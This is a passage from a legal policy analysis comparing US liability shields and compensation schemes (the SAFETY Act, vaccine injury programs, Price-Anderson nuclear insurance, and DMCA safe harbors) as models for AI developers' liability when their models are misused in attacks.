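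The statute does not list the claims that the government contractor defense bars, but DHS concludes that a certified seller cannot be liable for a design defect or a failure to warn unless the victim proves that the seller deceived the department during its review. A suit over one badly made detector might survive, since *Boyle* does not protect a contractor whose equipment departs from the specifications, but the damages cap would still apply.

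### Whom victims can sue, and after which attacks

DHS reads the Act to let victims sue only the seller over the detector's performance, not the airport that bought it, the supplier of its parts or anyone else. The rule counts an independent laboratory that tested the product as a contractor, so victims could not sue the laboratory either. DHS reasons that victims would otherwise get around the cap by suing a customer, which would then demand repayment from the seller.

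An AI developer might benefit from this without applying to DHS. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had bought a designated monitoring service from another company, and the service failed to spot the attacker. If DHS is right, the hospitals could not sue the developer over that failure. The hospitals would argue that they were suing over the developer's own April update, and the court would have to decide which company's mistake the case was about.

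A court might reject DHS's reading. The department relies mainly on a sentence in the statute that allows suits "only for claims for injuries that are proximately caused by sellers." But another provision requires the seller's insurance to protect suppliers and customers "to the extent of their potential liability," which would be strange if suppliers and customers could not be liable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so judges would now decide the question themselves.

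These protections apply only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an attack meets the statute's three requirements for an act of terrorism. The attack must be unlawful, it must do harm in the United States, and the attacker must have used, or tried to use, a weapon or other means of inflicting mass destruction, injuries or losses on Americans or their institutions. The attacker does not need a political motive. DHS counts financial harm, and it counts attacks launched from abroad if the harm occurs in the United States. A ransomware gang's attack on American hospitals could therefore qualify.

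The secretary must make this decision personally, though almost everything else in the program can be delegated, and the statute sets no deadline for it. The main legal effect of declaring an attack covered would be to reduce what its victims can collect, and a seller cannot know in advance whether the secretary will be willing to make that declaration.

### The MGM case

The best-known attempt to use the Act came from a buyer, MGM Resorts. On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into the crowd at a country music festival, killing 58 people that night and injuring hundreds more. MGM owned both the hotel and the festival grounds. Victims sued the company or prepared to, and many argued that the hotel should have noticed a guest bringing in an arsenal over several days.

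MGM's defense depended on DHS's certification of services from another company, Contemporary Services Corporation, which supplied security at the festival. In July 2018 MGM began suing more than 1,000 victims in federal courts, seeking a declaration that it owed them nothing rather than money. It argued that the shooting was an act of terrorism and that the Act did not allow suits against the security company's customers. If MGM had won, the victims could have sued only the security company, which would have benefited from a presumption that the contractor defense applied.

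MGM's argument had two weak points. The secretary of homeland security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, so MGM had to argue that the shooting met the statutory definition. The certified guards also worked at the festival, while the gunman prepared in the hotel, so victims could argue that a claim about hotel security had nothing to do with the guards' services.

The courts never ruled on either point. MGM's lawsuits against survivors of the massacre caused a public backlash, and the parties went into mediation. They announced a settlement in October 2019, and a Nevada judge approved it in September 2020. More than 4,000 claimants shared $800 million, of which MGM's insurers paid $751 million. MGM did not admit liability.

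A payment of that size suggests that MGM and its insurers were not confident of winning under the Act, but it is weak evidence of how strong their legal argument was, because a hotel company also has commercial reasons to stop fighting its own guests in court. The settlement shows that a shield can be hard to use in public, even for a company that believes it is entitled to one. An AI developer might face the same difficulty if it invoked immunity against injured hospital patients.

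Courts have rarely considered the Act in any other case. It is still unclear whether a buyer escapes liability, and whether a court would apply the cap if the secretary never ruled on the attack. Companies deciding whether to apply and insurers pricing their policies must therefore rely largely on DHS's own interpretation.

### Provisional and block approvals

A full designation is meant for technology already proven in operational testing or use. A bomb detector that works in the laboratory but has never been tested in a crowded airport would struggle to qualify, and its maker might be afraid to run that test without legal protection. The 2006 rule addresses this with a provisional tier, which DHS calls a developmental testing and evaluation designation.

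The provisional tier gives the seller the same kind of protection on tighter terms. DHS can limit where and how the seller uses the technology. The designation should last no longer than the testing reasonably requires, with a presumed maximum of 36 months, and DHS can revoke it at any time by notifying the seller. It covers only attacks that happen while it is in force, whereas a full designation continues to protect the seller for every unit sold during its term. DHS can also approve technology on these provisional terms for emergency use, such as during a period of heightened threat.

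In its paperwork estimate, DHS assumes 20 provisional applications a year, compared with 130 for full designation. The provisional tier is still the more natural precedent for frontier models, because developers change them often and keep learning about their risks after release.

Block approvals speed up the review of familiar technology. DHS can approve a category of products if they rely on established performance standards or defined technical characteristics. A company selling such a product then does not have to submit evidence of its technical merits, and DHS normally decides on the application within 60 days. Because DHS relies on its earlier review of the standard, a gap in the standard would carry over to every seller the block approval covers.

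### A thousand approvals and little evidence

The program started slowly. DHS approved six technologies in the program's first sixteen months, from October 2003 to February 2005, and 68 in the next fourteen. DHS's *SAFETY Act Application Kit*, published a few months after those figures, reported more than 90 approvals since March 2005.

DHS credited better procedures. It had also begun reviewing products while government agencies were deciding whether to buy them. The numbers alone cannot show whether reviewers became more efficient or less demanding. A rejection rate might help answer that question, but DHS keeps rejections secret.

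By the program's fifteenth year the total had passed 1,000, according to the trade publication HSToday. DHS approved another 75 technologies in 2025, and most of the host stadiums for the 2026 soccer World Cup had protection, according to a review of the year reprinted in UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. This uptake shows that companies think the legal protection is worth the paperwork.

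It is less clear that the public gets technology it would otherwise have gone without. The latest approvals in DHS's *Designations*, the official list, run to November 2026. They include an X-ray scanner for vehicles and software that combines security data on a single display, the kind of products Congress presumably had in mind. But they also include high-security fencing, unarmed event staff, and the security programs of a Manhattan office tower and two stadiums, in Tampa and Chicago. A Major League Baseball stadium would surely have guards and cameras without a liability shield. DHS has discretion to approve such programs anyway, and it may have good reasons, for instance if protection persuades a stadium to improve its security, but the short descriptions on the list do not include them.

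In its economic analysis for the 2006 rule, DHS conceded that approved products might have "a lower average effectiveness against terrorist attacks" than products already on the market. It reasoned that when liability is a serious threat, companies develop only the technologies in greatest demand, which may be especially effective, and that a shield makes it worthwhile to develop weaker ones too. DHS still tentatively concluded that the public would benefit, because it thought liability was discouraging too much useful work.

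That conclusion can be right even if average quality falls. If an airport has one excellent detector and adds a mediocre one at an unwatched door, average quality falls but security improves. If the airport buys the mediocre detector instead of the excellent one because government approval makes them look equivalent, security gets worse. DHS did not separate these cases in its analysis. Doing so would require data on how approved products perform and what they replaced, and much of the performance data is in the confidential applications.

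Lawsuits normally expose a product's failures, but they have not done so under the SAFETY Act because its protections apply only after an attack that the secretary calls terrorism, and such attacks are rare. DHS has therefore approved more than 1,000 technologies without a court having to determine what victims lose because of the protection. Courts would probably face that question much sooner under a safe harbor for AI misuse, given how many people and states are already suing OpenAI.

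## Who compensates the injured when lawsuits are barred or capped?

Under the SAFETY Act, victims of a covered attack share whatever insurance the government required the seller to carry, and no fund pays the rest. Three other federal shields have their own ways of paying the injured. A tax on each dose finances a fund for people hurt by childhood vaccines, Congress pays for a separate program covering emergency vaccines and drugs, and the owners of nuclear plants insure one another. The childhood vaccine program has compensated about half of the claims it has decided, compared with about 1% for the emergency program.

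### The vaccine fund

In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents blamed the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine for their children's disabilities. Its makers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Lederle, the only US maker that stayed in the market, estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales in damages. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. Injured families were unhappy too, because lawsuits were expensive and hard to win.

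Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first file a petition against the secretary of health and human services, not the manufacturer. A special master, an officer of the US Court of Federal Claims, decides the case. The law allows only eight special masters.

The Vaccine Injury Table determines how a patient can prove that a vaccine caused an injury. It lists the injuries associated with each of 16 vaccines and how soon after the shot each must begin. If a patient's injury matches the table, such as a shoulder injury that starts within 48 hours of a flu shot, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. A patient whose injury doesn't match must offer a medical theory connecting it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and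 effect, and suitable timing. Neither patient has to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

Successful petitioners receive money for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The award for a death is $250,000, and the program does not award punitive damages. It also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for a losing petition, if the petitioner filed it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The money comes from a trust fund financed by a tax of $0.75 on each dose, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains.

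By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions. The program had compensated 13,310 of them and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the program. The fund had paid $5.67 billion, of which $5.02 billion went to petitioners and the rest covered lawyers' fees and costs.

These figures do not measure how often vaccines cause injuries, because about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was to blame. Even so, awards are rare, at about one for every million doses, and steady enough for a small tax to cover them. The fund spent roughly $0.66 per dose distributed from 2006 to 2024, a little less than the tax.

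The program is slower than Congress intended. The statute gives special masters 240 days to decide a petition, but HRSA says the average case takes two to three years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and the special masters resolve about 1,300 a year.

### Leaving the program to sue

A petitioner who dislikes the special master's decision can reject it, give up any award and sue the manufacturer. A petitioner can also withdraw if 240 days pass without a decision. Most cases take longer than that, so most petitioners could withdraw, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2014 that few did.

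In 2022 hundreds of people sued Merck, the maker of the Gardasil vaccine against HPV, and most of them had first gone through the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. One lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). The chief special master refused to pay that lawyer's fees in one such case because the petition showed that it had been filed only to clear the way for a lawsuit. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who had missed the program's filing deadline could not sue Merck.

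People who leave the program have fewer grounds for suing than ordinary plaintiffs. A manufacturer that followed federal rules is generally immune from claims that it failed to warn patients, as long as it warned either the patient or the doctor. Special masters' findings about the injury are not admissible on liability or damages, so a plaintiff has to prove the case from the beginning. Since 2011, plaintiffs have also been unable to argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

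### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah Bruesewitz was a baby when she received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 in the following month. Her parents filed a petition in 1995. A special master denied it but awarded $126,800 in lawyers' fees and costs. In 2005, the family sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

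The case depended on a sentence in the 1986 Act that protects manufacturers from liability for "unavoidable" side effects if the vaccine was properly made and came with proper warnings. By six votes to two, the Supreme Court held that this bars every design defect claim over a vaccine's side effects. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so if that made the side effect avoidable, the word "unavoidable" would have no purpose. He also noted that the sentence mentions manufacturing and warnings but not design, the third kind of product defect.

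Design defect suits compensate the injured and push companies to improve their products. Scalia thought Congress had provided for both in other ways, through the fund and through federal agencies charged with improving vaccines. Manufacturers paid for the fund in exchange for protection, and he doubted that Congress could have brought them back into the market by taxing them while leaving them open to design claims.

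Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design could eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Otherwise, she warned, nobody would make sure that manufacturers updated vaccine designs as science advanced. Scalia replied that her test was hopelessly vague because it set no limit on how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was acceptable. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the wording left the question close but sided with the majority, partly because letting juries judge vaccine design would "substitute less expert for more expert judgment," as the New York Times reported.

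The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Bruesewitz* observed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed rules on how companies manufacture drugs but none that mention design defects. Scalia took this as a sign that Congress never meant to leave design claims in place. But the gap also supports Sotomayor's worry, because a regulator that approves a vaccine as safe and effective may not have asked whether the company could have made a safer one, and after *Bruesewitz* juries can't consider that question.

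In the hospital case, the developer's April update looks most like a design defect. If Congress copied the vaccine law, the hospitals would lose their design-defect claim and depend on the fund.

### Who was supposed to make vaccines safer

The 1986 Act required the health secretary to promote childhood vaccines with fewer and less serious side effects. It also created a Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines, which issued its last report in 1998, according to KION, a California news station. In 2011, when the Supreme Court majority relied on federal agencies to improve vaccines, the task force had not issued a report for 13 years.

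Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, funded a lawsuit over this against Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in May 2025. Some experts considered the suit performative because Kennedy used to lead the group and had talked about reviving the task force. The health department announced in August that it was reinstating the task force, whose purpose it described as improving vaccine safety and oversight (HHS, 2025). *HHS Reinstated Vaccine Safety Task Force After CHD Sued the Agency*, from the group's news service, stresses that the law called for a progress report to Congress every two years.

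Defenders of the old arrangement say the safety work never stopped. TechTarget's *HHS restores defunct task force on childhood vaccine safety* reports that the task force faded away because successive administrations lost interest, and that two other federal advisory committees took the lead. David Higgins, a pediatrician quoted in the Washington Post's *HHS revives child vaccine safety panel sought by anti-vaccine activists* (2025), said vaccines get more safety evaluation than any other medical product. Rizek's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025) notes that the 1986 Act also led to the national system for reporting suspected side effects.

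Higgins is answering a different complaint from Sotomayor's, because monitoring can show that an existing vaccine is safe without anyone pressing its maker for a better one. The critics are right that the task force's reports stopped, but that doesn't support their broader claims that vaccines are dangerous or show that vaccine design stopped improving. During the 1990s, US doctors switched to a newer version of the DTP vaccine that causes fewer reactions, and Wyeth stopped making the old one in 1998.

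Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Revived Vaccine Panel Poised to Endorse His Skepticism* reports that the head of the American Public Health Association worries Kennedy will decide on the outcome first and arrange the revived panel's process to match. Kennedy's department says career scientists will staff the panel and follow the evidence.

Kennedy has also tried to change which vaccines the government recommends. He dismissed all 17 members of the main vaccine advisory committee, and in January 2026 his department dropped its universal recommendations for several childhood vaccines, including flu and rotavirus. A federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March. In October, he began a department-wide effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, which includes a new clinic and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries, according to The Jerusalem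 Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

These disputes could affect who gets compensated, because the secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them by regulation. In 2017, the department added shoulder injuries caused by the injection itself. In January 2021, it issued a rule removing them, which it later rescinded. The Congressional Research Service notes speculation in the press that Kennedy may try to add autism, though opponents could challenge such a rule in court. An earlier wave of autism petitions helped lengthen the average case to five and a half years. If autism were added, vaccines would be presumed to cause a common condition, and the fund could face far more claims than the tax was meant to cover.

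### Immunity by declaration

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. The health secretary triggers its protection by declaring that a disease or other threat is, or may become, a public health emergency. The declaration, which no court may review, lists the vaccines, drugs and devices it covers. Those who make, distribute or administer them are then immune from almost all suits over injuries the products cause.

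The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim must prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

- the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose
- it knew that it had no legal or factual justification
- it disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit

A manufacturer has a further defense if federal drug law regulates the conduct. The suit then fails unless the government has taken successful enforcement action against the manufacturer, so a victim with strong evidence of misconduct could still lose because officials had not acted.

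Everyone else must turn to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives its record up to June 1, 2026:

| Stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed since the program began | 14,760 |
| Decided | 8,004 |
| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |

Fewer than 2% of the decisions favored the claimant. HRSA denied most of the other claims before considering the medical question. It denied 3,081 because the required medical records were missing and 2,673 because the claimant had missed the one-year deadline, which together account for 73% of denials. Among the eligible claims and those denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury, about 8% succeeded.

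The standard of proof is demanding. Unless claimants meet the terms of an official injury table, they need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. Agency staff, not a judge, decide claims, and the program does not pay for lawyers. In the childhood program, petitioners have three years to file, and the fund usually pays for a lawyer. The two programs' success rates are not directly comparable, because the programs cover different products and lawyers may screen out weak petitions. But a claimant without a lawyer is surely more likely to miss a deadline or leave out a record.

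Payments can be as small as the $30.93 that HRSA (2025) lists for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The program covers only expenses and lost income that nobody else has paid, not pain and suffering. Payments for deaths are much larger. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP (2026)*, a post on a blog that follows the program, reports a payment of $370,376, the same as the federal death benefit for public safety officers.

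The program has at least sped up. It had decided only a quarter of its claims by June 2024, according to GAO's *COVID-19*, and more than half two years later. Moving the COVID-19 vaccines to the childhood program would require an act of Congress and could overwhelm that program. People had filed almost 11,000 COVID-19 vaccine claims by March 2026, which would take the childhood program's special masters about eight years to decide at their current pace.

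### How nuclear plants insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 lets victims of a nuclear accident sue and arranges for money to be available if they win. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of funding. Each plant's owner must buy $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system pay equal shares of the excess, called retrospective premiums, even if they had nothing to do with the accident.

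Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in damage. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners share the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. They don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $9.5 billion would take a little over four years.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, or $165.9 million with a possible 5% surcharge. The ceiling for the whole system is about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress must decide whether to provide more. The Act does not specify where that money would come from.

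In return for the cap, plant owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. They cannot argue that they were careful or that a victim was partly to blame, so victims need to prove only the size of their losses and that the accident caused them. This waiver applies only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classifies the accident as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The NRC declined to do so after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst accident at a US commercial plant.

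The insurance worked well at Three Mile Island. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't use, and some families sent money back. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total cost at about $71 million, including litigation that lasted until 2003. No accident since 1957 has used up the first layer of insurance, so the industry has never had to collect retrospective premiums.

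The first layer is cheap for the plants, averaging about $1.5 million a year per site. Regulators raised its coverage from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Later that year, Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Existing reactors would have kept their coverage for as long as they operated even without the extension, so it mainly benefits companies that build new ones.

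Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and spares it from paying in full for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar US accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply once for each reactor. Victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

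Supporters reply that the system guarantees compensation that victims might not get, or might wait much longer for, through ordinary lawsuits, and that it has cost taxpayers little. The low cost so far is weak evidence, because the subsidy would take effect only in a rare disaster that has not happened yet. The argument about guaranteed compensation is stronger, because a company with unlimited liability can still pay only what it has. Japanese law set no cap on the Fukushima operator's liability, but the company could not pay on its own and the government had to step in.

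But that argument supports the shared insurance rather than the cap. Congress could require the same two layers and still let victims pursue the responsible company's remaining assets. The industry answers that it would not build new reactors without a limit. Whether a cap also makes plant owners less careful is a separate question.

### Paying for harm done through an AI model

| | Childhood vaccines | Emergency products | Nuclear plants |
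|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturers, through a tax on each dose | Taxpayers | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners |
| What victims must prove | A match with the table, or causation | Direct causation, to a high standard, or a match with a table | Causation and losses; also fault, unless the waiver applies |
| Can they sue the company? | Yes, after using the program, but not over design | Only for willful misconduct | Yes, up to the cap |
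| Record | 13,310 petitions compensated | 90 claims paid | About $71 million for the largest accident |

Any of these compensation schemes would face two problems if Congress applied it to AI. The first is proving what caused the injury. A vaccinated patient's medical record shows the product and the date, but the best evidence that the hospitals' attacker used a particular AI model is probably in the developer's logs, if the developer kept them. If the attacker ran a downloadable model on a private computer, there may be no logs. The second problem is that losses may be correlated, with many arriving together from a shared cause. The April update reached every user at once, so the attack on the hospitals might be one of dozens that month.

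A fund like the one for vaccines would need something to tax, such as subscriptions or computing use, and a table of harms that the fund presumes an AI model caused. The table might cover an attack if the developer's logs contain a request from the attacker's account for the code used in it. Developers would have to keep those logs and hand them over. The law would also have to penalize missing logs, or a developer could avoid being linked to attacks by keeping poor logs.

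A fund like this would suit frequent, modest losses, such as chatbot-assisted fraud. It would have trouble covering the hospitals' $1 billion loss, which is almost five times what the vaccine fund paid out in all of fiscal year 2025. The government could set the vaccine tax sensibly because vaccine injuries are rare and occur at a fairly steady rate, but nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted attacks.

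The emergency model handles correlated losses better because the federal government can borrow to cover a bad year. To cover AI harms, it would need a large enough appropriation, a much lower standard of proof, and a longer deadline, since investigators may take more than a year to work out how an attacker used an AI model. Justifying the use of taxpayers' money would be harder. During an epidemic, the government wants companies to produce a vaccine quickly and urges people to take it, whereas a developer that releases a commercial AI model usually decides to do so on its own.

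A nuclear-style pool would make the developers pay. If five of them joined, with the same $500 million first layer, insurers would pay half of the hospitals' loss and each developer would owe $100 million. To match the roughly $15 billion in the nuclear industry's second layer, each would have to be able to pay $3 billion. The largest developers might manage that, but a start-up could not. The nuclear law addresses this problem by leaving reactors below 100 megawatts out of the second layer. It caps their total liability at $560 million, and the government pays whatever their insurance does not cover up to that limit.

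The pool could also make claims easier to prove. If an attacker had used several companies' models, the hospitals would not need to establish whose model caused the damage, as long as all the developers were members. They would still have to show that AI contributed to the attack, because a waiver of defenses removes only arguments about fault. The pool would pay them nothing if the attacker had used only nonmembers' models.

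Correlated losses are a greater danger to an AI pool than to a nuclear one. When one reactor fails, the other 94 can normally keep selling electricity and pay their share. If several developers' models had the same weakness, those developers could all face claims at once, perhaps while losing customers. Private insurers might refuse to provide the first layer for the same reason. US insurers already exclude nuclear accidents from their policies, and they might also stop covering AI-related attacks in the hospitals' policies, which would leave the hospitals more dependent on the pool.

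Congress would also have to define what counts as a single incident. If 100 attackers exploited the same flaw, the ceiling would be about $16 billion using the nuclear figures if the law treated the attacks as one incident, and about $1.6 trillion if it treated them as 100. A $16 billion ceiling might leave most victims only partly paid, while five companies could not pay $1.6 trillion.

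## What happens when protection depends on what a company knows?

Section 512 of the Copyright Act gives a video site an affirmative defense to copyright suits over its users' uploads if the site behaved as the statute requires. Nobody inspects the site before it gets this protection. Some of the requirements depend on what the site knew, which can make it legally risky for a company to look for problems.

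Congress passed section 512 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A copyright owner can collect up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, without proving any loss, so damages could bankrupt a site full of pirated songs. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) points to early rulings suggesting that a platform could be liable even for copying it knew nothing about. Copyright owners feared that the internet would make piracy effortless. Congress protected online services from damages in exchange for their help in removing pirated material.

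### What a hosting service must do

The U.S. Code contains separate safe harbors for carrying data, storing temporary copies, hosting users' material and linking to material elsewhere. A host such as YouTube owes no damages for what a user posts if it meets these conditions:

- It does not know that the material infringes copyright, and it is not aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge.
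- If it gains either kind of knowledge, it quickly removes the material.
- It also quickly removes material when a copyright owner sends a proper notice.
- It does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carries it out.
- It accommodates "standard technical measures," meaning tools for identifying or protecting copyrighted works that copyright owners and online services have agreed on.

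A court can still order a protected host to block material or close an account. A user who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter notice. The host must generally restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner sues the user first.

Under the law, a service can keep its protection without "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity," so copyright owners do most of the searching. They know their own works and can look for them on public sites.

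### How looking for problems can create risk

In 2007 Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube's managers knew that piracy was common on the site, and had estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2012 that such estimates were not enough by themselves for YouTube to lose its protection. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that courts require knowledge of specific infringements. If general awareness were enough, a service would have to search for the infringing clips, which it need not do under the statute.

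Some of the best evidence against YouTube was a March 2006 report by one of its founders, Jawed Karim. He named popular shows whose clips were on the site and suggested that YouTube would benefit from removing blatantly illegal material before anybody complained. The appeals court thought a jury could infer that Karim had found particular clips, and it sent the case back to the trial court. YouTube won there again in 2013, keeping its protection, and the companies settled the following year.

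*Mavrix v. LiveJournal* shows a similar danger in reviewing what users submit. LiveJournal, a blogging service, hosted a celebrity gossip forum whose moderators, mostly volunteers led by a LiveJournal employee, reviewed every submission and published about a third. Mavrix, a photo agency, sued over 20 of its pictures. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a jury should decide whether the moderators were acting as LiveJournal's agents. If they were, LiveJournal might count as having published the photos itself, and the safe harbor covers only material that a host stores at a user's direction. The court also told the trial judge to consider whether watermarks on some photos had made the infringement obvious. A forum that published everything without review would have faced much less risk from either argument.

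Companies do not always lose protection when they screen content. In 2018 the same appeals court let a pornography site keep its protection even though its operators checked uploads for child abuse images.

The court in the YouTube case held that willful blindness can count as knowledge of a specific infringement. Under the Supreme Court's definition, which Ochoa quotes from a patent case, a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Negligence and even recklessness are not enough. A host that never sets up a review team is probably safe under this test, but one that cancels a review because it expects bad results may not be.

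### Why hosts remove material that may be legal

Once a copyright owner complains, a host has a strong reason to remove the material even if the complaint is wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016). They interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. They also took random samples from more than 108 million removal requests that companies, mainly Google, had given to a public archive over six months in 2013, and checked each sampled request by hand.

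In the main sample of 1,826 requests, 4.2% targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work. One request meant to protect the singer Usher's songs targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. The researchers found that 28.4% raised questions about their validity, for instance because they didn't properly identify the work or the use might have been legal. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, the figure was 70.2%, but one person had sent more than half of those requests. Without them, it was 36.8%.

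These figures don't measure how often hosts wrongly remove material. A questionable request may turn out to be valid, and 99.8% of the requests in the six-month archive concerned Google's web search, which links to material rather than hosting it. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes press reports for applying the "almost 30 percent" figure to all takedown requests, and stresses that Google helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues acknowledge their results don't extend to other services, and write that Google had no say in their methods or findings. They may also have undercounted errors, because they generally assumed a request was valid if the material had already disappeared.

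The interviews better explain why hosts take material down. A host that wrongly leaves material up risks damages of up to $150,000 per work, but it risks almost nothing by wrongly removing material, because users rarely object and would struggle to win a lawsuit. One provider that does review borderline cases described rejecting a notice as "betting the company." Four services said they removed everything they received a notice about.

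An AI developer could react the same way if it would lose its protection for failing to act on a reported danger. After a weak complaint that its model helps hackers, it might block all questions about network security, including those from people who defend hospital computers.

Fear of liability also led some services to search for infringement even though the law did not require it. Nine of the 29 services in the study either processed notices automatically or went beyond the statute, for example by filtering uploads. One service that filters said the DMCA left too much uncertainty about a "potentially catastrophic" risk. So penalizing knowledge does not always stop companies from looking, particularly when they doubt that ignorance will protect them.

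### The technical standards that never arrived

In 1998 Congress expected copyright owners and online services to agree quickly on standard technical measures. By 2020 they had not agreed on any, according to a letter from the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) to two senators. Every service that wants protection must accommodate such measures, but without an agreed measure, this condition has never required a service to do anything.

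The statute makes agreement difficult. A measure must come from a "broad consensus" of copyright owners and services, through an open process involving several industries, and must not impose substantial costs on the services. Publishers, record companies and film studios told the Copyright Office that services also have a reason to prevent agreement, because a service can lose its protection by interfering with a measure once it becomes standard. Technology companies replied that the internet has become too varied for common standards and that voluntary tools work better. Both explanations could be right, since a company with a good tool of its own has little to gain from a binding standard.

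The Copyright Office published a broader report on section 512 in 2020, after five years of study. It concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew," but it recommended fine-tuning the law rather than replacing it. In the 2022 letter, the office proposed clarifying that consensus does not have to be unanimous and allowing one company's tool to become a standard if enough others accept it. It declined to recommend that the government choose the standards. ICLE, a law and economics research center, sees promise in a bill that would let officials develop standards through rulemaking.

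If a safe harbor required AI developers to follow whatever safety standard their industry agreed on, they would have the same reason not to agree on one. Ohio's AI bill avoids this problem because the state attorney general approves each verifier's plan.

### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications sells internet access. A company that only carries data has nothing to take down, so its safe harbor does not require it to answer removal notices, but it must still have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Cox kept serving accounts that copyright owners had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and a court ruled that it had lost its protection. Sony and other music companies then brought their own suit. A jury awarded them $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

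On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It held that Cox was not liable and so did not need a safe harbor. The music companies had relied on contributory infringement, a doctrine that makes one party responsible for another's copying. Lower courts had long applied it to anyone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, required intent instead. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show that the company encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it. It is not enough that a company sells ordinary internet access to people it knows are pirates.

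Sony had objected that this would leave the DMCA safe harbor with no effect, since Congress had no reason to protect companies that cut off repeat infringers if companies that kept serving them were not liable either. Thomas answered that the law "merely creates new defenses," as quoted in Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. Failing to qualify for a defense does not make a company liable. Under the statute, a service's failure to qualify must not count against its other defenses, which supports Thomas's reading.

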